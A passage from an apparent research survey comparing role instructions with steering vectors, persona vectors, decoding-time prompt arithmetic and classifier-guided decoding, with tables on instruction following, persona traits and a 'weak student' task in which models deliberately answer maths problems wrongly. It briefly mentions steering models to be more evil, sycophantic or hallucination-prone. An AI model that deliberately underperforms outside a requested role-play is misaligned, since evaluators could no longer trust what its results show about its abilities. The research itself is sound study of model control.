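Heyman and Vandeputte also tested formatting instructions from a benchmark called IFEval, in which a script checks whether the model obeyed. The instructions include writing without commas, using only lower case, and producing JSON, a standard data format. Imitating the prompt's activations worked less well here, so the best versions of PSR were mostly trained to make the prompted answers more probable. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, with coherence in brackets:

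| Model | Prompt | PSR, one layer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 62.8 (89.1) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 (88.6) | 54.9 (89.5) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.7 (87.6) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 (94.8) | 66.1 (95.5) | 93.1 (94.6) |

All four models follow more instructions when a role instruction is combined with a vector than with either method alone. The drop in coherence ranges from almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B to six points on Mistral-7B. A developer with access to the activations can therefore use both.

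*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers one explanation for why the effects of prompting and steering add up. It treats examples in a prompt and steering vectors as two ways of shifting the model's belief about which behaviour the context calls for. In Llama-3.1-8B, the behaviour became more likely along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, and steering shifted the curve. On this account, a vector can supply some of the evidence that the prompt lacks. The experiments used worked examples, though, and a one-line role may behave differently.

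Five of the twelve types of formatting instruction contain a detail to fill in, such as the number of sections. PSR learns one direction per type, so it cannot distinguish two sections from three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, all-layer PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models. Many role instructions also contain such details. For example, a prompt can describe an engineer with ten years of experience, which a vector for "expert" cannot specify.

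### Can one vector replace a persona?

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether a stored vector could stand in for a longer persona. One of the eight personas was a senior software engineer who watches for single points of failure, and the tasks included reviewing a system design. Xu recorded the activations of Gemma-2-2B under four prompts: a plain persona with a plain task, the special persona alone, the special task alone, and both together. Subtracting the plain case gives an effect Δ_X for the persona and Δ_Y for the task. If the two simply add up, then

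h_XY ≈ h_plain + Δ_X + Δ_Y

Xu replaced the real activation at the last token of the prompt with this sum and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The median at layer 14 was 0.23, so the sum was a fairly good substitute while the persona was still in the prompt.

Once Xu replaced the persona with "a thoughtful person", the substitution stopped working:

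| Change at the last token of the prompt | Median KL divergence from the full persona |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.05 |
| Stored sum at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Real activation from the full prompt at layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Stored sums at nine layers | 3.01 |

Even the real activation closed only a small part of the gap, so the sum's inaccuracy wasn't the main problem. The model needs the persona's text in its context because its attention heads keep attending to that text as it writes.

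A test on longer answers supports this explanation. Xu looked for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer, in answers of 80 tokens. They appeared in 16 of 24 answers with the persona in the prompt, and in only one without it. When Xu left the persona in the prompt but subtracted its effect at the last token, the words still appeared in 15 answers. This result also weakens the evidence that the effects of persona and task add up. If the model can recover from losing the persona's effect at one token, it can probably recover from a poor approximation of that effect.

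Xu's negative result applies to changing a single token of the prompt in small models. Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors act at every token and do reproduce a trait without any instruction. But a broad trait like sycophancy is much easier to reproduce than the word choices of one particular engineer.

The steering method in *Memory Inception* (2026) fits Xu's explanation. It adds entries to the KV cache, the store of keys and values that attention heads read from, so later tokens can attend to the entries much as they would to a prompt. The method performed about as well as prompting and better than a constant vector, and the paper estimates that the entries took up less storage than the prompt.

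### Steering only the first step

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about changing one token. They proved that, in a single attention head and under certain conditions, altering an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. An added token contributes one more term to each sum in the attention formula. For example, if the existing token has a weight of 3 and the added one has a weight of 1, the altered token needs a weight of 4 and a value made up of three quarters of the old value and one quarter of the new one. The match generally holds for only some queries, and longer prompts make it harder to maintain. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that it extends to a whole model generating text freely.

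They then applied ordinary difference-in-means vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a model steered only at the last prompt token began its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. These brief interventions often kept most of the control gained by steering every token, and the models did better on exam questions and maths problems.

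Prompting did well at making answers positive or polite and at getting a model to box its final maths answer. Steering was better at producing refusals and at getting the model to leave out the box. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models may already tend to box their answers, so a prompt works when it matches a habit but has difficulty overriding one. The default assistant's manner is also a habit, and a role instruction may have the same difficulty overriding it.

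These results are compatible with Xu's because the two studies set different standards for success. Xu required the model to predict nearly the same words as it would with a detailed persona, while Zhu and Zhu asked only whether an answer was polite or correctly formatted. A small influence at the start of an answer can be enough to make it polite or correctly formatted, since the model's first words become part of its context. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through those words or through some lasting internal state.

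### Keeping the answer coherent

Izawa and colleagues looked for a way to make a trait stronger without ruining the text. They print example answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which they gave both a role instruction for the trait and a persona vector of increasing strength. The humorous model explained how to recycle household items. The "loser" persona, a defeatist who expects to fail, advised somebody who had missed a deadline.

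| α | Humour | Coherence | Defeatism | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (role instruction only) | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The role instruction alone made the recycling advice funny, and adding the vector mainly damaged the advice. At the highest strength, the answer was little more than the word "like" repeated. The instruction alone produced only a weak defeatist role, which the vector strengthened considerably with a moderate loss of quality. These are single answers, but they suggest that a vector is most useful when the prompt alone produces a trait weakly.

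Common benchmarks can miss this kind of collapse. For every trait except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's written answers had become incoherent.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the problem came from adding the vector to the residual stream, as researchers normally do. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and it carries information about much more than personality. The team traced the persona vector through the layers and found that its direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. They scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the vector. Three heads stood out in each model, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the team named them style modulation heads.

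The heads also seem to be part of how a role instruction works. When Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen a trait prompt and switched off the high-scoring heads in three layers, the trait score dropped sharply while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Switching off randomly chosen heads did not cause a similar drop in the trait score.

They then steered only the three heads and compared this with steering in other places. For humour in Qwen, the trait score averaged 60.7 over coherence scores of 80 and above, while steering the residual stream at the end of the layer gave 17.8. In this test, the vector had to overcome system prompts that told the model to be serious. Izawa and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the prompt instructed the model to show a trait and they subtracted the vector. Across both tests, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and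 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

The reverse test matters because prompts are weak at removing concepts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that prompting works better than steering for adding a concept but fails to remove one. It also found that instruction-tuned models, which include almost every model people chat with, are hard to steer.

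Izawa and colleagues rely on a judge model for the trait and coherence scores. Three people agreed with the judge on about 92% of pairs, but each pair contained one answer that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so this gives little evidence of how well it judges closer cases. The study compares different places to steer, but it doesn't compare any of them with a role instruction, so it doesn't establish that steering three heads is better than prompting. The heads also vary by trait. For hallucination in Qwen, they had to steer three different heads in another layer. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, they found such heads spread over several layers, which would make the method harder to apply.

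## Mixing attributes by combining prompted models at decoding time

Many roles require several attributes, and a single prompt doesn't always produce all of them. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-Chat-13B to be both an alien and a human, then asked it what a UFO is. It answered only as an alien who travels through space with "my pet Gleeb".

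They then ran the model under two separate prompts, one for the alien and one for the human, and combined the two sets of next-token probabilities. A simple sum gave a mostly human answer, full of "you know" and "like". Another combination, which they call the union, kept both characters. The speaker greeted the user as a "fellow human" and then mentioned "my fellow beings from Earth-2294387523498".

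These are single answers from a model more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how well current models blend two roles. But later methods for combining attributes use the same arithmetic.

### Adding and subtracting prompts

Let Q_i(x) be the probability of token x when the model runs under prompt i, and let λ_i be the weight a developer gives to that prompt. The combined model is

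P(x) = softmax( Σ_i λ_i log Q_i(x) / Σ_i λ_i )

Dekoninck and colleagues derive this formula from KL divergence, the measure of difference between predictions that Xu used. P is the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of its divergences from all the prompted models. P is a compromise between the models when the weights are positive, while a negative weight moves the output away from that model's prompt.

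For example, "twice formal minus plain" gives a weight of 2 to a prompt for formality and −1 to the model without that prompt. Doubling a logarithm squares the probability, and subtracting one divides by it, so each token's new probability is proportional to formal² / plain. Here are invented numbers for three possible first words:

| Token | Plain | Formal | Formal² / plain | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
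| "Certainly" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| "Sure" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| "Yeah" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The formal prompt raised the probability of "Certainly" from 0.2 to 0.5, and the formula raises it further, to 0.78. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked for an interesting fact about pandas, the model with only the formal prompt began with "Certainly!" and called pandas fascinating creatures. The combination produced an answer that addressed the reader as "user" and gave the panda's scientific name.

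Subtraction can also help a model avoid a topic. An instruction such as "do not mention cats" puts cats into the context and can make the model more likely to mention them. Subtracting a model prompted to talk about cats avoids this side effect. In another example, subtraction changed which sense of "child" the text reflected. A model with a child prompt wrote a fairy tale suitable for children, in which a princess outwits a grumpy dragon. After the researchers subtracted 0.6 times a model with an adult prompt, the story sounded as if a child had written it, with a unicorn that "pooped ice cream".

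### Why the sum lost the alien

Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so a token does well in the sum only if both prompts make it reasonably likely. The union instead gives each token the higher of its two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(x) = softmax( max(log Q_1(x), log Q_2(x)) )

Suppose that the model has written "I saw it with my" and must choose among three words:

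| Token | Human prompt | Alien prompt | Equal sum | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "wife" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| "friend" | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| "podmate" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The sum favours bland words that suit both characters, while the union favours words typical of one or the other. This probably explains the UFO answers, since an alien could easily say "you know", but a human is unlikely to mention a pet called Gleeb. The union is also biased, because it can pick a human word and then an alien one, so the speaker may seem to alternate between two characters. The answer in the example reads like an alien pretending to be human, which is only one way of combining the two characters.

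The union is also useful for subtraction. Dekoninck and colleagues had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan and subtracted 0.96 times the union of the ordinary model and one prompted to be toxic. Before rescaling, this formula leaves a token's probability unchanged unless the toxic prompt makes the token more likely. A token that is 5% more likely under the toxic prompt falls to about a third of its ordinary probability, and one that is twice as likely falls almost to zero. Average toxicity on Llama-2-13B fell from 0.288 to 0.201. An earlier method, which subtracts 0.6 times the toxic model from every token, reached 0.208 with less natural text. Choosing between the two methods' replies, GPT-4 had almost no preference on this model, 40% to 38%, but preferred the union more clearly on two others. The comparison didn't include a plain instruction to be civil.

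### Strength and cost

Dekoninck and colleagues tested how precisely the weights control an attribute. They combined system prompts for attributes such as happy, simple, formal and sports-related, changed one weight at a time, and had the model complete 1,000 everyday tasks. Separate classifiers measured each attribute in the answers.

The attributes strengthened smoothly, and mostly nearly linearly, as their weights increased. The exception was sports, which increased substantially only when the formula began to subtract the ordinary helpful model, and then exceeded the level that a sports prompt reached alone.

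The text became slightly less natural. The researchers measured this with perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The highest perplexity was 6.2 for any combination and 4.8 for any single prompt.

Running the model under several prompts also takes longer. Two four-part formulas took 97 milliseconds per token, while the ordinary model took 25. The researchers reduced this to between 43 and 46 milliseconds by using some parts of the formula to draft several tokens and running the other parts only to check them.

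### Learning the weights from a user's choices

In these examples a person picks the weights. Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, estimates them from a user's choices between pairs of answers. It scores each answer by how much more likely a prompt such as "You are an emotional AI assistant" makes it than the base prompt does. If s_0 is the base prompt and s_i the prompt for attribute i, the score of answer y to question x is

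r_i = log p(y | x, s_i) − log p(y | x, s_0)

A small model can compute this for any existing answer, so nobody has to train a separate scorer for each attribute.

For every comparison, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score. It adds up these differences to get a total d_i for each attribute, and then scales the totals so that the squares of the weights add up to one:

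p_i = d_i / √(Σ_j d_j²)

Suppose a user's preferred answers scored 4 points higher in total than the rejected ones on "emotional" and 3 points lower on "formal". Dividing each difference by the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5, gives weights of 0.8 and −0.6.

To write a new answer, Drift runs the small model under each prompt and adds the weighted differences to the logits h of a larger model:

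h_new = h_large + (1/β) Σ_i p_i (h_i − h_0)

The number β sets the overall strength, and a smaller β makes the effect stronger. Here is an invented example with β = 1 and two possible first words:

| | "Oh" | "First" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large model's logit | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference made by "emotional" | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Difference made by "formal" | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Weighted total | +2.2 | −1.0 |
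| New logit | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The negative weight on "formal" reverses that prompt's effect, so both attributes make "Oh" more likely, and its probability rises from 27% to 90%. The calculation is again the weighted sum, with the small model's output under the base prompt subtracted to isolate the effect of each adjective.

The scaling discards the strength of a user's preferences, so a user who mildly prefers emotional answers can get the same weights as one who strongly prefers them. It also treats each attribute separately, so if "concise" and "direct" favour the same answers, both get a large weight and Drift counts one preference twice.

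Kim and colleagues began with about 40 candidate attributes and used the seven most informative to generate text. Given 50 comparisons from an invented persona, Drift predicted the persona's further choices better than a reward model trained on 500. Drift's accuracy levelled off after about 100 comparisons. The weights are easy to interpret. For a real user who practised languages with chatbots, "concise" had the highest weight and "old-fashioned" the lowest.

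In the test of generated answers described earlier, Drift learned from 100 comparisons per persona. It beat the unmodified model 61% to 63% of the time on both Llama and Gemma, compared with 55% or 56% for the best competing method. The test had no role-prompt baseline.

Drift also makes the model's predictions less certain. The average entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend excluding the least likely tokens when sampling.

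### The same attributes as text

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. It uses a list of 42 attributes modelled on Drift's but writes the chosen ones into the prompt. For instance, if the user asks whether governments hide UFO sightings, EXACT adds the line "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic" after the question. Yu and colleagues call this decoding-time personalization because it doesn't change the model's weights. But it is a form of prompting, since it doesn't directly change the logits either.

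EXACT chooses three attributes for each of the user's past comparisons. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the attribute that most increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a new question, EXACT finds the most similar past question and reuses its three attributes.

The attributes change with the question because people's preferences also change with it. One user in the data preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but prose for advice on last-minute studying. A fixed role can't satisfy both preferences unless it specifies when each applies.

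Yu and colleagues tested whether each method could predict which of two summaries a user had preferred, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's past choices copied into the prompt | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Drift | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| EXACT | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |
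| EXACT with one fixed set of attributes | 57.4 | 57.2 | 54.2 |

EXACT beats Drift on all three models, by about 5 to 8 percentage points here and by about 5 to 10 on a second dataset of real users' choices. However, the version of EXACT with fixed attributes, which is closest to an ordinary role instruction, does slightly worse than Drift. EXACT's advantage therefore comes from matching the attributes to the question, not from expressing them as text. Drift might also improve if it used different weights for different questions.

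A Gemini model also judged generated summaries, using the user's past choices as a guide. EXACT beat the unmodified model in 72% to 78% of comparisons, and Drift beat it in 66% to 69%. With only 150 questions per model, the gaps between EXACT and Drift on Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. The gap on Gemma, 78% against 66%, is more convincing.

The study offers some evidence on whether models newer than Llama-2 can combine attributes from a prompt. Accuracy rose as the number of attributes increased from one to about five, and then levelled off. Yu and colleagues suggest that further attributes are redundant or conflict with the others, since the prompt doesn't rank them by importance. But this test measures which of two existing answers the prompt makes more likely, so a model could pass it and still write an answer that is concise without being analytic.

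### Classifiers as the source of control

A classifier can take the place of the attribute prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token x, given the context c and a wanted attribute a, is proportional to the model's own probability times the chance that the text will have the attribute:

p(x | c, a) ∝ p(x | c) · p(a | c, x)^λ

FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. The model's probability for each possible next word is multiplied by the classifier's probability raised to the power λ, which sets the strength of the classifier's influence. Suppose a model gives "First" a probability of 0.6 and "Oh" 0.4, and a classifier for emotion gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.36, so "Oh" becomes twice as likely as "First".

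FUDGE has to run its classifier on every candidate token, so it considers only the most likely ones. A later method, Director, adds an output layer to the language model that rates the whole vocabulary at once. Unlike prompting, both methods need labelled examples, but a classifier can recognise properties that are hard to describe in words. For instance, Dekoninck and colleagues used a detector of machine-written text to steer a model to write more like a person.

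Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, address a problem with the fixed exponent. It applies the classifier just as strongly when grammar almost dictates the next word as when many words would fit. Their method raises the language model's probabilities and the classifier's probabilities to separate powers, each of which depends on that distribution's entropy e:

α = 1 + 1 / (1 + e)

An entropy of 0 gives a power of 2, and an entropy of 4 gives 1.2. The language model's own prediction therefore gets more weight when the next word is almost certain. Like the token-specific coefficients in PSR, this varies the strength of the control from token to token.

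### Does a classifier beat a prompt?

Shin and colleagues compared these methods with prompting on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model had to continue a conversation with one of six emotions or one of four dialogue acts, such as asking a question. Separate classifiers then checked the replies. Most of the decoding experiments used DialoGPT, a conversation model with 176 million parameters, while the prompts went to Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often the reply had the requested attribute:

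| Model and method | Emotion alone | Dialogue act alone | Both requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, prompt | 76.3% | 40.1% | 58.7% and 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Director with ECO | 75.7% | – | – |
| DialoGPT, FUDGE with ECO | 81.0% | 46.4% | 66.4% and 45.6% |
| DialoGPT, Director with ECO | 82.8% | 71.6% | 81.2% and 61.2% |

Shin and colleagues conclude that decoding methods remain more useful than prompts for balancing control and fluency. But in the only comparison that uses the same model, the prompt is slightly better at producing the emotion and scores slightly lower for grammar (90.1 against 90.6).

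The other comparisons vary the model as well as the method. On MultiWOZ, another set of conversations, Director without ECO produced the right dialogue act 67% of the time with DialoGPT and only 41% with Llama-2. The prompt's poor result for dialogue acts may therefore be due more to Llama-2 than to prompting.

The prompt was also very basic, describing the model as a dialogue system for everyday conversation and giving the attribute as a label. One of the four dialogue acts is "commissive", a technical term for a statement that commits the speaker to something, such as "I'll take that course." The prompt didn't define this term, whereas the decoding methods' classifiers learned the categories from more than 13,000 labelled replies. A definition and a few examples would have made the comparison fairer.

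When the prompt requested an emotion and a dialogue act together, the success rate for each fell sharply, and the grammar score dropped to 85.2. These drops are better evidence than the single alien answer that prompting handles combined attributes poorly. But decoding on Llama-2 also did worse with combined attributes. On MultiWOZ, Director's success rate fell from 66% to 60% for emotion and from 41% to 24% for dialogue acts when it had to produce both. ECO raised these rates to 66% and 29%, recovering all of the loss in emotion but less than half of the loss in dialogue acts.

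### When the attribute overwhelms the sentence

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Air-Decoding* that when decoding-time control exceeds a certain strength, the text has plenty of the wanted attribute but quickly stops making sense. They call this attribute collapse.

Their example is a positive continuation of "The painting". They compare two versions of GPT-2, one adapted to positive reviews and the other to negative ones. The positive version gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative version gives it 0.01. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05. The weight of each word is the positive version's share of the total:

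- "good": 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.909
- "of": 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375

The method multiplies the ordinary model's probabilities by these weights, with each weight raised to a power that sets the strength. At a strength of 1, this multiplies the odds of "good" over "of" by 2.4. At a strength of 5, it multiplies them by about 84, which could easily outweigh the ordinary model's preference for "of" and produce "The painting good".

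Zhong and colleagues reduce the imbalance by replacing each probability p with −1/ln p before computing the weights. This keeps the words in the same order but brings their values closer together. The weights become 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", so the advantage at a strength of 5 is only about 6 to 1.

In tests on GPT-2, Air-Decoding produced the requested sentiment 97% of the time. Its text had a perplexity of 27, and people rated its fluency at 4.0 out of 5. GeDi, an earlier method that also compares models for opposite attributes, produced the requested sentiment 94% of the time, but its text had a perplexity of 170 and a fluency rating of 2.6.

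The "good" and "of" example can't fully explain the improvement, because Zhong and colleagues used a strength of 140 for these results, and at that strength even the smaller gap between the two weights would be overwhelming. They acknowledge that they haven't established the fundamental reason the correction works.

Attribute collapse resembles the damage Izawa and colleagues found when they made a persona vector too strong. A role instruction has no multiplier to increase, so it can't push the model's predictions to such extremes in the same way. But a prompt doesn't guarantee good text, as the drop in Llama-2's grammar score shows.

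### Adding several steering vectors

Developers can also combine attributes by adding several steering vectors to the model's activations:

v = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …

The result of adding vectors depends on the angles between them. Researchers measure these angles with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors (those at right angles), and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. If two vectors have length 1, adding both moves the activations along the first by 1 plus their cosine similarity. Orthogonal vectors therefore don't change each other's effect, at least geometrically.

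*ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" in one layer of a model. Adding both at equal strength would move the activations only 0.55 units towards "concise", because each attribute partly cancels the other. "Casual" and "empathetic" have a similarity of 0.46, so adding them would move the activations 1.46 units towards each and make both attributes stronger than intended. The vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum. *ORBIT* proposes rotating the activations instead of adding vectors to them.

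The addition works well when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. *PERSONA* combined a vector for inventiveness with one for nervousness:

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 |
| One vector at a time | 88.4 | 45.6 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 |

Each trait is almost as strong in the combination as it is alone. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found the same pattern for attributes as different as the answer's language and its conciseness. Vectors combined better the closer they were to orthogonal, provided each was applied at a suitable layer and strength. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a theorem that, under its assumptions, a moderate coefficient is enough to express two orthogonal traits together. It also proves that suppressing one trait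 while keeping another becomes harder as their vectors overlap.

Many personality traits overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vector for agreeableness had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with openness and −0.55 with neuroticism. Forcing all the trait vectors to be orthogonal made steering much less effective, probably because the part two vectors share belongs to both traits. The researchers instead orthogonalized only the pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

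A combination of traits may also involve something that neither vector contains. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tested this with pairs of traits from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as logical analysis together with the exploration of new ideas. The researchers extracted a vector directly from characters who scored high on both traits and compared it with the best weighted sum of the two separate vectors. They measured the part that the sum couldn't reproduce, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match at all:

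| Model | Sum of the matching traits | Sum of unrelated traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The matching traits explain much of the combined vector but not all of it. In Gemma, even unrelated traits give a fairly close match, so its lower numbers don't show that its traits combine better. The study didn't test whether steering with the weighted sum affects the model's behaviour in the same way as steering with the directly extracted vector. Jung's categories also have less scientific support than the Big Five, so the details may not carry over to better-established traits.

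In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made steering vectors for 36 writing styles, including formal, sarcastic and rhyming text. They combined up to four at a time while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote emails and summaries. They tried making the vectors orthogonal before adding them, applying each at a different layer, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the styles became significantly weaker as more vectors were combined, and the researchers had to retune the settings each time to balance style against coherence.

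Geometry explains part of this. An average of four vectors contains each one at only a quarter of its strength. Orthogonal vectors don't cancel each other when summed, so each keeps its full strength, but the sum of four such vectors of equal length is twice as long as any one of them and disturbs the activations more.

Some of the styles were hard to produce even on their own. Subbiah and colleagues found that vectors worked well for features that run through a whole text, such as a formal tone or step-by-step structure. They worked badly for screenplay format and for rhyme, which depends on a few particular words. Many vectors were also less effective for writing summaries and emails than for answering general questions, the task the researchers had used to make them. A developer who wants a formal, rhyming summary may therefore find that one of the two vectors fails even when used alone.

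## When the default assistant shows through the role

A model playing a six-year-old may still give iron's melting point as 1,538 degrees Celsius. Dong and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they think makes helpful, correct and articulate answers so probable that a role only partly displaces them. They call this tendency the assistant prior.

A rival explanation is that the role instruction is too vague. "You are a six-year-old" doesn't specify whether the user wants a child's voice, a child's knowledge or both. Someone writing a children's quiz, for example, might want the right answer in simple words. Dong and colleagues also mention this problem but don't try to separate its effect from that of the assistant prior.

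If the cause is a vague role, writing out what the child doesn't know should fix the answer. If the cause is post-training, the model should still drift towards correct and helpful answers under a detailed prompt, and a model without post-training should be easier to steer away from them.

### Amplifying the system prompt

Dong and colleagues' remedy is called system prompt strength. They run the model under the role prompt and again under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and enlarge the difference between the two sets of logits:

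z = z_role + α(z_role − z_default)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to 1 gives the same arithmetic as Dekoninck and colleagues' "twice formal minus plain". Here is an invented example in which the model has written "Iron melts when it's" and must choose between two words:

| | Logit of "1,538" | Logit of "really" | Probability of "really" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default prompt | 6 | 1 | 1% |
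| Role prompt, α = 0 | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Role prompt, α = 1 | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Role prompt, α = 2 | 0 | 7 | 99.9% |

The role moves both logits in the right direction, but "1,538" starts so far ahead that it remains the more likely word. The formula can only enlarge a difference that the prompt already makes. So when amplification produces the wanted behaviour, the model had probably already inferred what the role implied, but the default answer had outweighed it.

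Dong and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models and five tasks. On IFEval, a task whose formatting instructions don't conflict with being a helpful assistant, accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points at α = 1, according to their table, although their text gives 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. Amplification also made the exact wording of the prompt matter less. On Qwen-2.5-7B, five versions of the same formatting prompt scored between 57% and 64% without amplification, and between 65% and 69% at α = 1.

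The other four tasks require a model to play a weak student, write at a child's reading level, refuse off-topic questions, or take on a trait or opinion.

### Playing a weak student

For the weak-student task, the models solved school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. These are the percentages they got right in each role:

| Model | Weak student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Strong student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
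| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

With ordinary prompting, the Qwen models were almost as good at maths when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. The best evidence for the assistant prior comes from the results at α = 1, where Qwen-2.5-14B lost about 60 points as a weak student and only 2.5 as a strong one, so the amplified prompt changed the role without doing much general damage. At α = 2 the strong student also lost 17 points, which suggests some of the weak student's errors at that setting came from damage to the model's reasoning.

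Dong and colleagues' claim that standard prompting cannot produce such a student is true only of the Qwen models. Olmo fell to 19% from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues also count every wrong answer as a success, so a model that wrote gibberish would get a perfect score, even though a real weak student solves some of the problems.

The task comes from *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, in which Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the vagueness explanation fairly directly. When they told models in one sentence to simulate a student with below-average maths performance, the outputs were identical to those for an above-average student. They then wrote a long prompt that described careless arithmetic, second-guessing, counting on fingers and anxiety. It told the model to make realistic mistakes and to add a comment wherever it showed one of these difficulties.

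They gave each model 100 GSM8K problems, three times over. In one variant the prompt included a worked example of a weak student's answer. In another, the model reviewed its first answer against the role and revised it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No role | Weak student | With an example | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
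| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |

A more detailed prompt clearly helped some models, so vagueness was part of the problem. But o1's accuracy didn't drop even with the detailed prompt. The transcripts may explain this, because in them models often made a mistake as instructed, then noticed it, corrected it and finished with the right answer. This was especially common with o1, and Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training to reflect on errors is responsible.

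o1's answers did sound different in the weak and strong student roles. A judge model compared the reasoning in the two roles and rated the contrast 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). A study that scored only the style of the answers would have counted the role-play as a success.

The drop to 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a second prompt can sometimes lower accuracy when the first one couldn't. But the effect almost disappeared when the prompt also described the student's racial background. Accuracy after revision went back up to between 88% and 91% for all three groups named.

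### Newer models and real pupils

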